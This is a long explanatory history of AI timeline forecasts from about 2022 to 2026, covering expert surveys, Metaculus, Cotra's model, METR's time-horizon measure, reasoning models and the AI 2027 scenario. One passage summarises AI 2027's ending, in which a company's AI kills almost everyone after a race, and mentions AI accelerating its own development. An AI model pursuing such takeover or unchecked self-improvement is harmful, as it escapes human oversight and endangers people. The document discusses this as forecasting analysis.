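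Another reader questioned why the new curve rises 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 but only one point a year in the following decade. Cotra replied that spending on AI was growing quickly from a low base and could not do so forever. She said that if the boom ended without transformative AI, progress would slow and so would the yearly increase in probability. The reader accepted this but thought that placing the slowdown right around 2040 required too much confidence.

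Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the most important came from reconsidering her earlier assumptions. First, she lowered her bar for what a transformative system must be able to do. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, she had defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She had assumed this would require a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most machine learning research and engineering would be enough.

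Cotra argued that AI developers would soon produce AI scientists. If the field needs another ten years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that make progress ten times faster would cut that to one year. The eventual effect on the world is the same, but a narrower system can cause it, and that system is probably smaller and cheaper to train. She attributed this change to discussions with other researchers and did not cite any experiment.

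One reader objected that the first reason on Cotra's list treats human labour as the main limit on AI research. The surprising scores on MATH and MMLU had come from fairly simple methods and a lot of computation. The objection is serious because, if researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips, ten times as many AI developers would not make progress ten times faster.

Her next reason was that training examples could be shorter than she had assumed. In her model, a system that learns from longer tasks needs proportionally more computation. A language model gets feedback after every token, which Cotra counts as about one second. A system learning a new skill from scratch might work for hours before getting any feedback. In 2020 she thought a transformative system would have to learn new skills efficiently, so her median estimate for the length of a training example was several hours.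 In 2022 she decided that AI could speed up AI research without this ability, because programming breaks into short tasks and there is a huge amount of existing code to learn from.

This led her to put significant weight on training that takes about as much computation as training a much larger GPT-3 would. Her earlier short-task scenario had assumed tasks lasting between one second and 1,000 seconds, with a typical value of 32. Reducing 32 seconds to one cuts the computation by a factor of 32, or five halvings. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, so on price alone the reduction would bring the date forward by about 12 years. Her median moved less than that because she shifted only part of her probability and the model also includes growing budgets and better algorithms.

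She had not concluded that AI was getting better at learning. GPT-3 could pick up a translation task from a few examples, but it already knew both languages, and a bilingual person would understand the task at once. She had also seen little evidence that researchers could train systems to learn long, unfamiliar tasks more efficiently than she had assumed.

Cotra made two further changes to the model's economics. She now expected profitable AI products to attract more research funding, and early AI systems to do some of the research. She also found that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, a difference equal to about eight years of falling prices at her assumed rate of improvement. She could in principle have got this input right in 2020.

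Only two of her reasons were new evidence about AI. The first was that deep learning had continued to improve with scale. But she had already given an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work, and raising that to 100% while changing nothing else would increase a 15% chance by 2036 to at most 19%, far short of 35%. The second was unexpectedly fast progress on tests such as MATH. Cotra counted this in favour of shorter timelines but was unsure how much weight to give it.

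She missed a larger problem, which was her model's assumption that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later found that they had improved by about 200% a year. A reader noticed that none of the 2022 changes had simply raised the model's rate. People had questioned that rate at the time, citing research in which the computation needed for one image recognition task halved every 16 months.

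Cotra also gave reasons for longer timelines, though she considered them much weaker. One was DeepMind's Chinchilla finding that training data should grow in proportion to a model's parameters. Her method bases the model's size on estimates of the brain and then works out how much data it needs. She had assumed that data grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, so a model 1,000 times larger would need about 250 times as much. Under DeepMind's rule it would need 1,000 times as much, which makes training about four times as expensive.

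Some readers found it strange that a more efficient way to train good models could delay AGI. Chinchilla raises the compute needed for AGI if the forecaster assumes a model of a certain size, trained with the most efficient ratio of data to parameters, but lowers it if the forecaster assumes a certain level of performance. The second view seems more natural, since laboratories could still use the old recipe whenever it worked better. Even so, data could run short. One reader compared an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text with the 22 trillion data points that Cotra's median system would need.

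Her other main reason was that she had expected to see more products built on language models by then, such as assistants that write emails and do simple shopping. Their absence suggested that the models were less impressive than they had seemed, or harder to turn into something useful. A reader proposed instead that large technology companies were afraid of the scandal a public chatbot might cause.

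## ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, AI researchers had moved their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence by only one year. By October 2023, they had moved it another 13 years earlier, to 2047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, said they now expected human-level AI much sooner than before. Metaculus users also shortened their forecasts, although they had made their biggest cuts before ChatGPT.

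### The surveys before and after

AI Impacts surveyed researchers a few months before ChatGPT's release and again almost a year after it, using nearly identical questions. For the 2022 survey, which ran from 12 June to 3 August, it contacted about 4,300 authors from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. The 2023 survey ran from 5 to 24 October and added four more publication venues. AI Impacts contacted around 20,000 authors for it, and 2,778 (15%) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the combined forecasts shown in the table.

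| Forecast | Summer 2022 | October 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 | 2 years earlier |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

The median forecast wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24. Assuming a constant annual chance of HLMI, this is equivalent to raising that chance from about 1.9% to 2.8%. The date by which HLMI was given a 10% chance moved much less, but it was only seven years away in 2022, so it could not have moved as far.

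More than half of the 48-year shortening in the FAOL forecast reversed an earlier lengthening. The FAOL date had moved from the 2130s to 2164 between 2016 and 2022, so the 2023 date was only about 20 years earlier than the 2016 one. The researchers' date for a 10% chance of FAOL, 2037, was later than in 2016. FAOL also remained almost 70 years behind HLMI, probably in large part because of how AI Impacts worded and ordered the questions.

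The wording affected the HLMI answers too, as it had in 2016. In 2023, respondents who named the year in which they expected a 50% chance of HLMI put it 17 years away, while the probabilities that others gave for fixed years implied 34 years. This difference is larger than the change between the surveys. But AI Impacts used both methods each time, and even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years from 2022. The change was also statistically significant among people who named years (*p* = 0.0001).

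A more serious worry is that the forecast shifted because different people responded, since AI Impacts did not follow the same individuals from one survey to the next. The added venues do not seem to explain the shift, because researchers who published in them gave similar answers to those who published at NeurIPS and ICML. Newcomers to the field are also an unlikely cause, because the forecast barely moved in the six years before 2022, when far more people must have entered and left AI research than in the fourteen months after.

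People who respond might also differ from those who don't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that people were paid to take part. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The clearest bias that AI Impacts found would make the forecast slightly too late, because people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner but were less likely to respond. A bias that was the same in both years could not produce a 13-year change. Nobody has ruled out that the bias grew after ChatGPT, for example because researchers who were excited or frightened by the new models became keener to answer, but the effect would have to be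 very large.

Researchers changed their minds more about when HLMI would arrive than about what it would lead to. In both 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents about an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Both times, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

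### Nearer milestones

AI Impacts also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, and 32 of these tasks appeared in both surveys. Researchers brought forward their dates for 21 of them and pushed back the other 11. On average, the dates moved one year earlier, compared with 13 years for HLMI, but most of the tasks were less than ten years away to begin with. If a researcher in 2022 expected a task in 2032, and a year later expected it in 2031, the wait fell from ten years to eight, or by 20%. The wait for HLMI fell by 35%.

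Some of the notable changes were in language tasks. IFLScience contrasted these with driving a truck and running a road race, whose forecast dates were further into the 2030s and had moved only slightly. The answers about whole occupations fit this pattern when compared with those from 2016. In 2023, researchers gave earlier dates than in 2022 for when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, but only the date for AI researchers was also earlier than in 2016.

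By 2023, researchers thought that most of the tasks on the list would probably be feasible within ten years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do the task in under a year if it chose to. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in a preprint of the same paper, listed six tasks that researchers expected to take longer:

| Task | Median wait in 2023 |
|---|---|
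| Work out the equations governing a virtual world | 12 years |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 years |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 years |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 years |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 22 years |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 years |

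Most of these are research tasks, and the two at the bottom are in mathematics. Even after seeing GPT-4, researchers therefore expected original intellectual work to be one of the last things AI would learn. They expected AI to prove publishable theorems only two years before HLMI, and to solve a Millennium Prize problem three years after it. The later date is hard to reconcile with the definition of HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better than human workers. The combined forecasts are inconsistent, though individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, because different people answered each question.

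Researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about that year. Part of the reason may be that AI Impacts kept tasks on the list even if AI could arguably do them already. Respondents could only name a future date or give a probability for one, so anyone who did not think AI had done a task would push its date back as the years went by. The task forecasts are therefore a poor guide to the long-run trend, though this problem matters less over the fourteen months between the two later surveys.

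### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and received 1,580 responses. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which announced the results in 2026, summarised them as "sooner than we thought". This suggests that timelines continued to shorten, but the announcement does not show by how much because it gives no median for HLMI or FAOL. The long delay before publication also meant that people kept using the 2023 result. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited 2047 as the most recent figure from a large survey of experts.

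### Metaculus

In late November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the median forecast on Metaculus's harder AGI question was 2040, according to Our World in Data. By late March 2023, less than two weeks after GPT-4 came out, users of another forum were discussing a median about ten years away, or roughly 2033. The forecast for weakly general AI had moved to about 2026, from June 2030 among top forecasters in July 2022. Both dates changed much less during the rest of 2023.

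GPT-4's test results were relevant to both questions. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored at about the 89th percentile in SAT mathematics and could take images as input. The weakly general AI question requires the 75th percentile and image input. The harder question requires an average of 90% on MMLU, on which GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with Chinchilla's 67.5% a year earlier. It also requires a robot to assemble a model car from instructions, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 provided little evidence about that. Forecasters who brought the date forward by seven years must have either expected robotics to follow language quickly or thought the language tests were the main obstacle.

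Metaculus users shortened their forecasts before AI researchers did. They sharply cut their forecast for weakly general AI in the spring of 2022, when PaLM and Gato appeared. AI Impacts began its 2022 survey after those announcements, but the researchers who answered it gave almost the same date for HLMI as respondents had in 2016. Something that happened later persuaded researchers, but the surveys cannot show what it was. The period between the 2022 and 2023 surveys included the releases of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and rival chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI and the first serious moves towards regulation.

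### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton told CBS in March 2023 that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 years or less. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the newspaper that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, but "without much confidence". He described his old forecast differently to CBS and the *Times*, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

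His main reason came from comparing artificial networks with brains. He said in interviews that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had perhaps one trillion, yet GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person. This made him suspect that the models had a better learning algorithm than the brain does. He also argued that many copies of a model can learn from different data and pool what they have learned, whereas people pass on knowledge slowly, through language. PaLM's ability to explain why a joke is funny had also impressed him.

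The comparison of connections shows that a network can store a great deal of knowledge in relatively few connections, but not that it learns efficiently from limited experience, because GPT-4 had read far more text than a person could in many lifetimes. Cotra had made a similar point about GPT-3 the year before. Hinton's argument about copies is sounder, and it explains why digital minds might eventually surpass people. However, it is little help in predicting when, because engineers had been able to copy neural networks for decades. Hinton began to take some facts he already knew more seriously because the models had started to perform better.

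Bengio signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away but now believed it could come within a few years or a few decades. He said ChatGPT had surprised him because it had become hard to tell whether one was talking to a person or a machine. He thought AI still lacked slow, deliberate reasoning, but that researchers might not need long to add it.

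Neither Hinton nor Bengio published a probability for each year or a calculation that others could check. Bengio's new range is wide enough to include the 2047 median from the researchers' survey, and Hinton's is mostly earlier. Their statements are better evidence that two well-informed people had been surprised than that AGI will arrive by any particular date. Both had spent their careers on neural networks and had been more optimistic about them than most of their colleagues, but the models still exceeded their expectations.

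### Why ChatGPT changed minds

ChatGPT was a modest technical advance on OpenAI's existing models. OpenAI made it by taking a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022 and fine-tuning it on conversations and human ratings of answers. Software developers had been able to pay for access to closely related models for months before its release. Anyone who had used those models regularly should have learned little about AI's abilities from ChatGPT.

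Forecasters could still have learned something from ChatGPT about how useful language models were. It reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months, which addressed Cotra's worry about the lack of products built on these models. Its success also supported a reader's explanation that companies had held back such products for fear of scandal. But Cotra had already considered the lack of products a weak reason to expect later AGI, so ChatGPT's success alone could not justify a very large change in forecasts.

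For everyone else, the chatbot mainly corrected an outdated picture of what AI could do. Trying a system has advantages over reading about its scores, because a researcher can ask about an obscure problem from their own work, change the question and see whether the answer still makes sense, without relying on a test that the developer chose. A person who believed that machines were decades away from holding a sensible conversation, and then had one with the chatbot, was right to revise any forecast that depended on that belief. But the experience can also mislead, because fluent writing is a much less reliable sign of understanding in a model trained to predict text than in a person.

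AI Impacts asked researchers whether their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. In 2022, 56% said it had, and in 2023, 60% did. Both figures are lower than the 67% from 2016, when the HLMI forecast was 2061. Researchers therefore did not report a marked acceleration in their own areas, which makes it more likely that they changed their forecasts in response to a few prominent systems than to progress in their own work.

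Their new forecast was nevertheless consistent with the progress they had seen first-hand. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, slightly sooner than the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI. This calculation assumes no slowdown near the end and does not account for areas that lag behind the median. Still, it suggests that the 2023 forecast was not a wild overreaction and that the much later dates given before ChatGPT may have been too cautious.

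GPT-4's exam results were new evidence about its ability, but people often read too much into them. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. The researcher Eric Martínez later argued that GPT-4's percentile was too high, partly because OpenAI's comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing it. Even an accurate percentile would not mean that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job. Exams are useful for judging people because those who pass can usually also manage a long case, remember a client's instructions and notice their own mistakes, but GPT-4 could pass without those skills.

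The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than the comparison with human candidates, because both models faced the same questions. It also showed that building better models still brought gains. People who had lost faith in scaling in 2021 had worried mainly that those gains had run out. A less famous result from OpenAI bore more directly on timelines. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI's researchers had accurately predicted its final loss from models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation. They had also predicted its success rate on a set of programming problems. In 2020 nobody could predict a model's abilities from its loss. OpenAI had now forecast at least one ability in advance, though it acknowledged that some others remained hard to predict.

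The attention ChatGPT received could bring AGI closer only indirectly, by attracting money and talented people to the field. Amazing millions of people did not make the chatbot more capable, and a forecaster who had already tried it should not count their amazement as further evidence. Most researchers would have had trouble separating these effects in 2023, when they were using the models, reading about the exams and hearing from newly worried colleagues in the same few months.

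## Reasoning models and agents, September 2024 to spring 2025

Timelines shortened again in the winter of 2024–25, while many people in the industry were losing confidence in larger pretraining runs. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. Much of the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had come from using more computation and data at this stage. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and early believer in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off.

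These reports did not show that the scaling laws had failed. Each further gain had always cost many times more than the last, so a company could get exactly the gains the laws predicted and still find the next step too expensive. Good training text was also running short. Either problem was a reason to expect AGI later. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 and thought that the "pretraining slowdown" had probably shaped his intuitions.

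By contrast, Metaculus users shortened their forecasts. Their median for the site's harder AGI question fell from roughly 2033 in the spring of 2023 to about 2030 or 2031 in early 2025, its low point for the year. Two years had passed, so the median wait had shrunk from ten years to about six. The most likely reason is that OpenAI had found another way to improve its models.

### How reasoning models work

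OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before answering.

The training starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with numerical answers or programming tasks with a set of tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often with thousands of tokens of working. A program checks the results, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. After many rounds, the model's working tends to become longer, with more checking of earlier steps and more changes of approach after a mistake.

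OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students. One showed accuracy rising steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and the other showed the same pattern for the computation the model used while answering. Forecasters, who had mostly projected the growth of pretraining, could now also project the growth of computation spent on reasoning. Progress could therefore continue in their forecasts even if pretraining had stalled.

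Laboratories were still spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, so they could increase it many times over before the cost became a serious obstacle. This was a good reason to expect fast progress for a year or two, but a weaker reason to expect it for a decade, because once reinforcement learning cost as much as pretraining, growth would again depend on building larger data centres. Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable way to tell good work from bad, which much human work lacks. How much reasoning models should shorten an AGI forecast therefore depended on whether skills learned in mathematics and programming would carry over to other work.

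### The results that changed minds

On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 12% of the questions correctly on average, and o1 answered 74%. OpenAI also tested o1 on graduate-level science questions, and the model got more than three-quarters right, compared with about 70% for experts with doctorates.

The larger surprise came on 20 December, when OpenAI announced o3. One of its tests was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Scores had risen only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation.

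The other result was on FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems that Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians. Some of the problems take specialists hours or days to solve. No earlier model had solved more than 2% of them, and OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25%.

Both scores had to be discounted somewhat. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of ARC-AGI's public training set, and the best ARC-AGI score cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. OpenAI had also paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems. The o3 that it released in April 2025 was a different model. It scored about 53% on ARC-AGI at a medium setting and around 10% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's tests. Forecasters who changed their timelines in December were therefore reacting to a model that was not for sale. Still, even the lower scores were far above GPT-4o's, and OpenAI had announced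 o3 only three months after the preview of o1.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download its parameters. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, about the same as o1. DeepSeek also described an experimental version trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first being trained on worked examples of reasoning. During training, that version's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

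R1 showed that o1's method was simple enough for another laboratory to reproduce within about four months, which made progress less likely to depend on one company's secrets. Since R1 only matched o1, it was not evidence that AI could do anything new.

A test in March 2025 supported the sceptics. Researchers gave several reasoning models, including R1 and versions of o1 and o3, the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the exam. Expert graders marked the full proofs, and no model scored above 5%. The models had learned from rewards for correct final answers, and they often reached an answer through flawed reasoning. This was a good reason not to read too much into the AIME scores, but it was out of date by July, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with written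 proofs.

### METR's time horizon study

Exam scores are hard to turn into a date for AGI because nobody knows which score would correspond to AGI. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, offered a measure that was easier to extrapolate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The main results use a 50% success rate.

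The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI spends on it. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish in minutes a task that takes a person two hours.

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest about 30 hours. These are some of their examples:

| Task | Human time |
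|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program to convert data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours |

To measure the human times, METR collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks, METR had no human attempts and relied on researchers' estimates. It then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve:

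*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so the model's predicted chance of success is 50% when a task is as long as the horizon.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about 50 minutes. The horizons of newly released models doubled roughly every seven months. A later revision of the study added o3, at 110 minutes, and put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

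The horizons were four to six times shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%, but they grew at almost the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates from this that models should be able to do a task 80% of the time about 14 months after they can do it half the time.

There were also signs that progress had sped up. The doubling time among 2024 models was 143 days (just under five months), and o3 was well above the long-run trend. But Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the recent trend because it rested on only seven leading models. The apparent speedup coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so it was unclear whether the faster pace would last or came from a one-time increase in spending on reinforcement learning.

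### From a doubling time to a date

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often need about that long to become useful. If the current horizon is *h*, the target is *H* and the doubling time is *D*, the wait is:

*D* × log₂(*H* / *h*)

Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes to 167 hours takes about 7.6 doublings, a 200-fold increase. At seven months per doubling, that would take 53 months from February 2025, until the summer of 2029. At four months per doubling, it would take about 31 months, until September 2027, almost two years earlier.

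A tenfold error in the human times would have a similar effect, adding or removing 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months at the slower pace. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues in defence of the method that growth is so fast that even a large mistake in measuring today's models changes the date by only around two years. Forecasters who had been arguing about 2040 or 2060 could reject the exact horizons and still find the trend alarming. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) later found that allowing for errors in the human times could more than double or halve a model's horizon but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

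The calculation gives a date for month-long software tasks, a much narrower milestone than AGI. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people, changing circumstances and results that are hard to judge. Models did worse on the "messier" tasks in the study, but improved on them at a similar rate to the less messy ones.

The human comparison also favored the models, because the people METR timed had never seen the projects. When METR tested this on a few of its own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for longer work, a task that takes a newcomer a month would take an experienced employee about 9 to 33 hours. At the seven-month doubling pace, models would need another 16 to 29 months to make up that difference.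 The study was strong evidence of rapid progress in software, but forecasters still had to decide how much longer models would need to do other kinds of work.

### AI 2027

On 3 April 2025, about two weeks after METR's study, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might surpass people. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote it with Scott Alexander, the Astral Codex Ten blogger, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Manuel, a reader who reposted the text on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it the best-researched account of AGI risk he knew.

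The story follows an invented company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are useful programmers but fail at simple errands. By early 2026 they make OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster than it would be without them, and by January 2027 three times as fast. Better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, and during 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival and its AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for long enough to make its AI safe.

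Lifland recalled in AXRP's episode *50* that Kokotajlo expected such an early date because he thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and companies mainly needed to train it for those. Reinforcement learning was a plausible way to do that, and METR had just measured how quickly AI was improving at long tasks. *AI 2027* separates its forecasts through 2026, which largely extend existing trends, from the much less certain ones for 2027, which depend on AI speeding up its own development.

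Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. AI Futures Project's later record of its forecasts gives AGI medians for two of the five authors, and neither had a median of 2027 when the story came out:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
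| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |

The year in AI 2027's title was close to the one its authors considered most likely for AGI. The most likely year can differ from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028, when the cumulative chance passes 50%. A forecaster who gives more weight to later years could have the same most likely year and a median of 2031.

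The team set the scenario in 2027 partly because that was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland told AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. AI 2027 added to the confusion by describing the rise to superhuman ability over the course of 2027 as "roughly our median guess".

The two authors' forecasts were eleven years apart at the start of 2024 but only three years apart by publication. Most of the narrowing came from Lifland, who moved his forecast to 2032 in December 2024. He did so after early versions of the team's forecasting model gave earlier dates than he expected, and after AI scored better than he had guessed on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks that METR also used in its study.

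The published model had two versions, one of which extended METR's trend. They gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. Lifland, the model's main builder, had a median of 2030 for that milestone, two or three years later than the model's, because he thought the model might be wrong or leave something out. His median for AGI was a year later. Both authors moved to later dates during the rest of 2025.

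### The same tests in late 2026

Newer models have since beaten nearly all the scores that surprised people that winter. By December 2025, an OpenAI model had answered every question correctly on a newer AIME, and the best published FrontierMath score had passed 40%. Chollet's team had replaced the original ARC-AGI puzzles with harder ones. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on this second version rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

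A third version of ARC-AGI, launched in March 2026, puts the AI in an unfamiliar interactive world without stating the rules or the goal. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that it reached 99.9% with a different adapter, so the software around a model can now matter as much as the choice of model.

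The time horizons METR measured grew faster than it had originally forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, a little over eleven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By then, doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of about two and a half hours, and doubling every four months about six. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the measured horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. METR had changed some of its tasks, but the seven-month forecast still looks clearly wrong for that year.

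The width of the interval shows that METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It is therefore still unclear whether reinforcement learning carries over to work without a clear test.

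*AI 2027* has held up unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that progress was several months ahead of the scenario, citing METR's estimate that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on real work inside OpenAI and Google and found that the scenario overstated the length of tasks AI can complete at an 80% success rate by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right, because AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks quickly while people still decide what to work on and check the results.

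## The lengthening of forecasts during 2025

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2035. Metaculus users' forecast for the harder AGI question also moved later after its low point in early 2025. AI models kept improving during this period, but these forecasters had already assumed fast progress, and some had given a good chance to an acceleration that did not happen. Several also decided that the gap between high test scores and useful work was larger than they had thought, and the AI Futures Project found mistakes in its own model.

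### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, code-named Orion, on 27 February 2025. It was the company's largest model so far, and developers paid 30 times as much for input text as they did with GPT-4o. Yet o3-mini, a cheap reasoning model, beat it on mathematics and science tests, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July. The comparison was a little unfair because OpenAI had not trained GPT-4.5 to reason at length before answering, but it suggested that reinforcement learning was now a better use of money than pretraining. Nobody knew how long the gains from reinforcement learning would last.

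GPT-5 followed on 7 August. It improved on o3 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, though its name had led many people to expect a similar jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explained how the release affected his forecast of when AI will be able to do all AI research and development without people.

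At the start of the year, Greenblatt had thought that more reinforcement learning and larger training runs might bring models to a time horizon of about eight hours by August, but METR measured GPT-5's horizon at roughly two and a quarter hours. The horizon had still grown faster than usual in 2025, doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. But the release of o3 might account for the whole speedup, with progress since then closer to the old pace. Greenblatt therefore expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years.

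Greenblatt then asked when AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, the point at which he thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially. At that success rate, METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 25 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 400 times longer, or 8.6 doublings, which would take four years at 170 days per doubling. To reach that length by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days, and Greenblatt gave that only about a 25% chance.

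After that first step, he thought it would take around two more years to automate all research engineering, and then between three months and a year and a half to automate the rest of AI research. Full automation by the start of 2029 would therefore require every step to be unusually fast. He cut his probability of full automation by then from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

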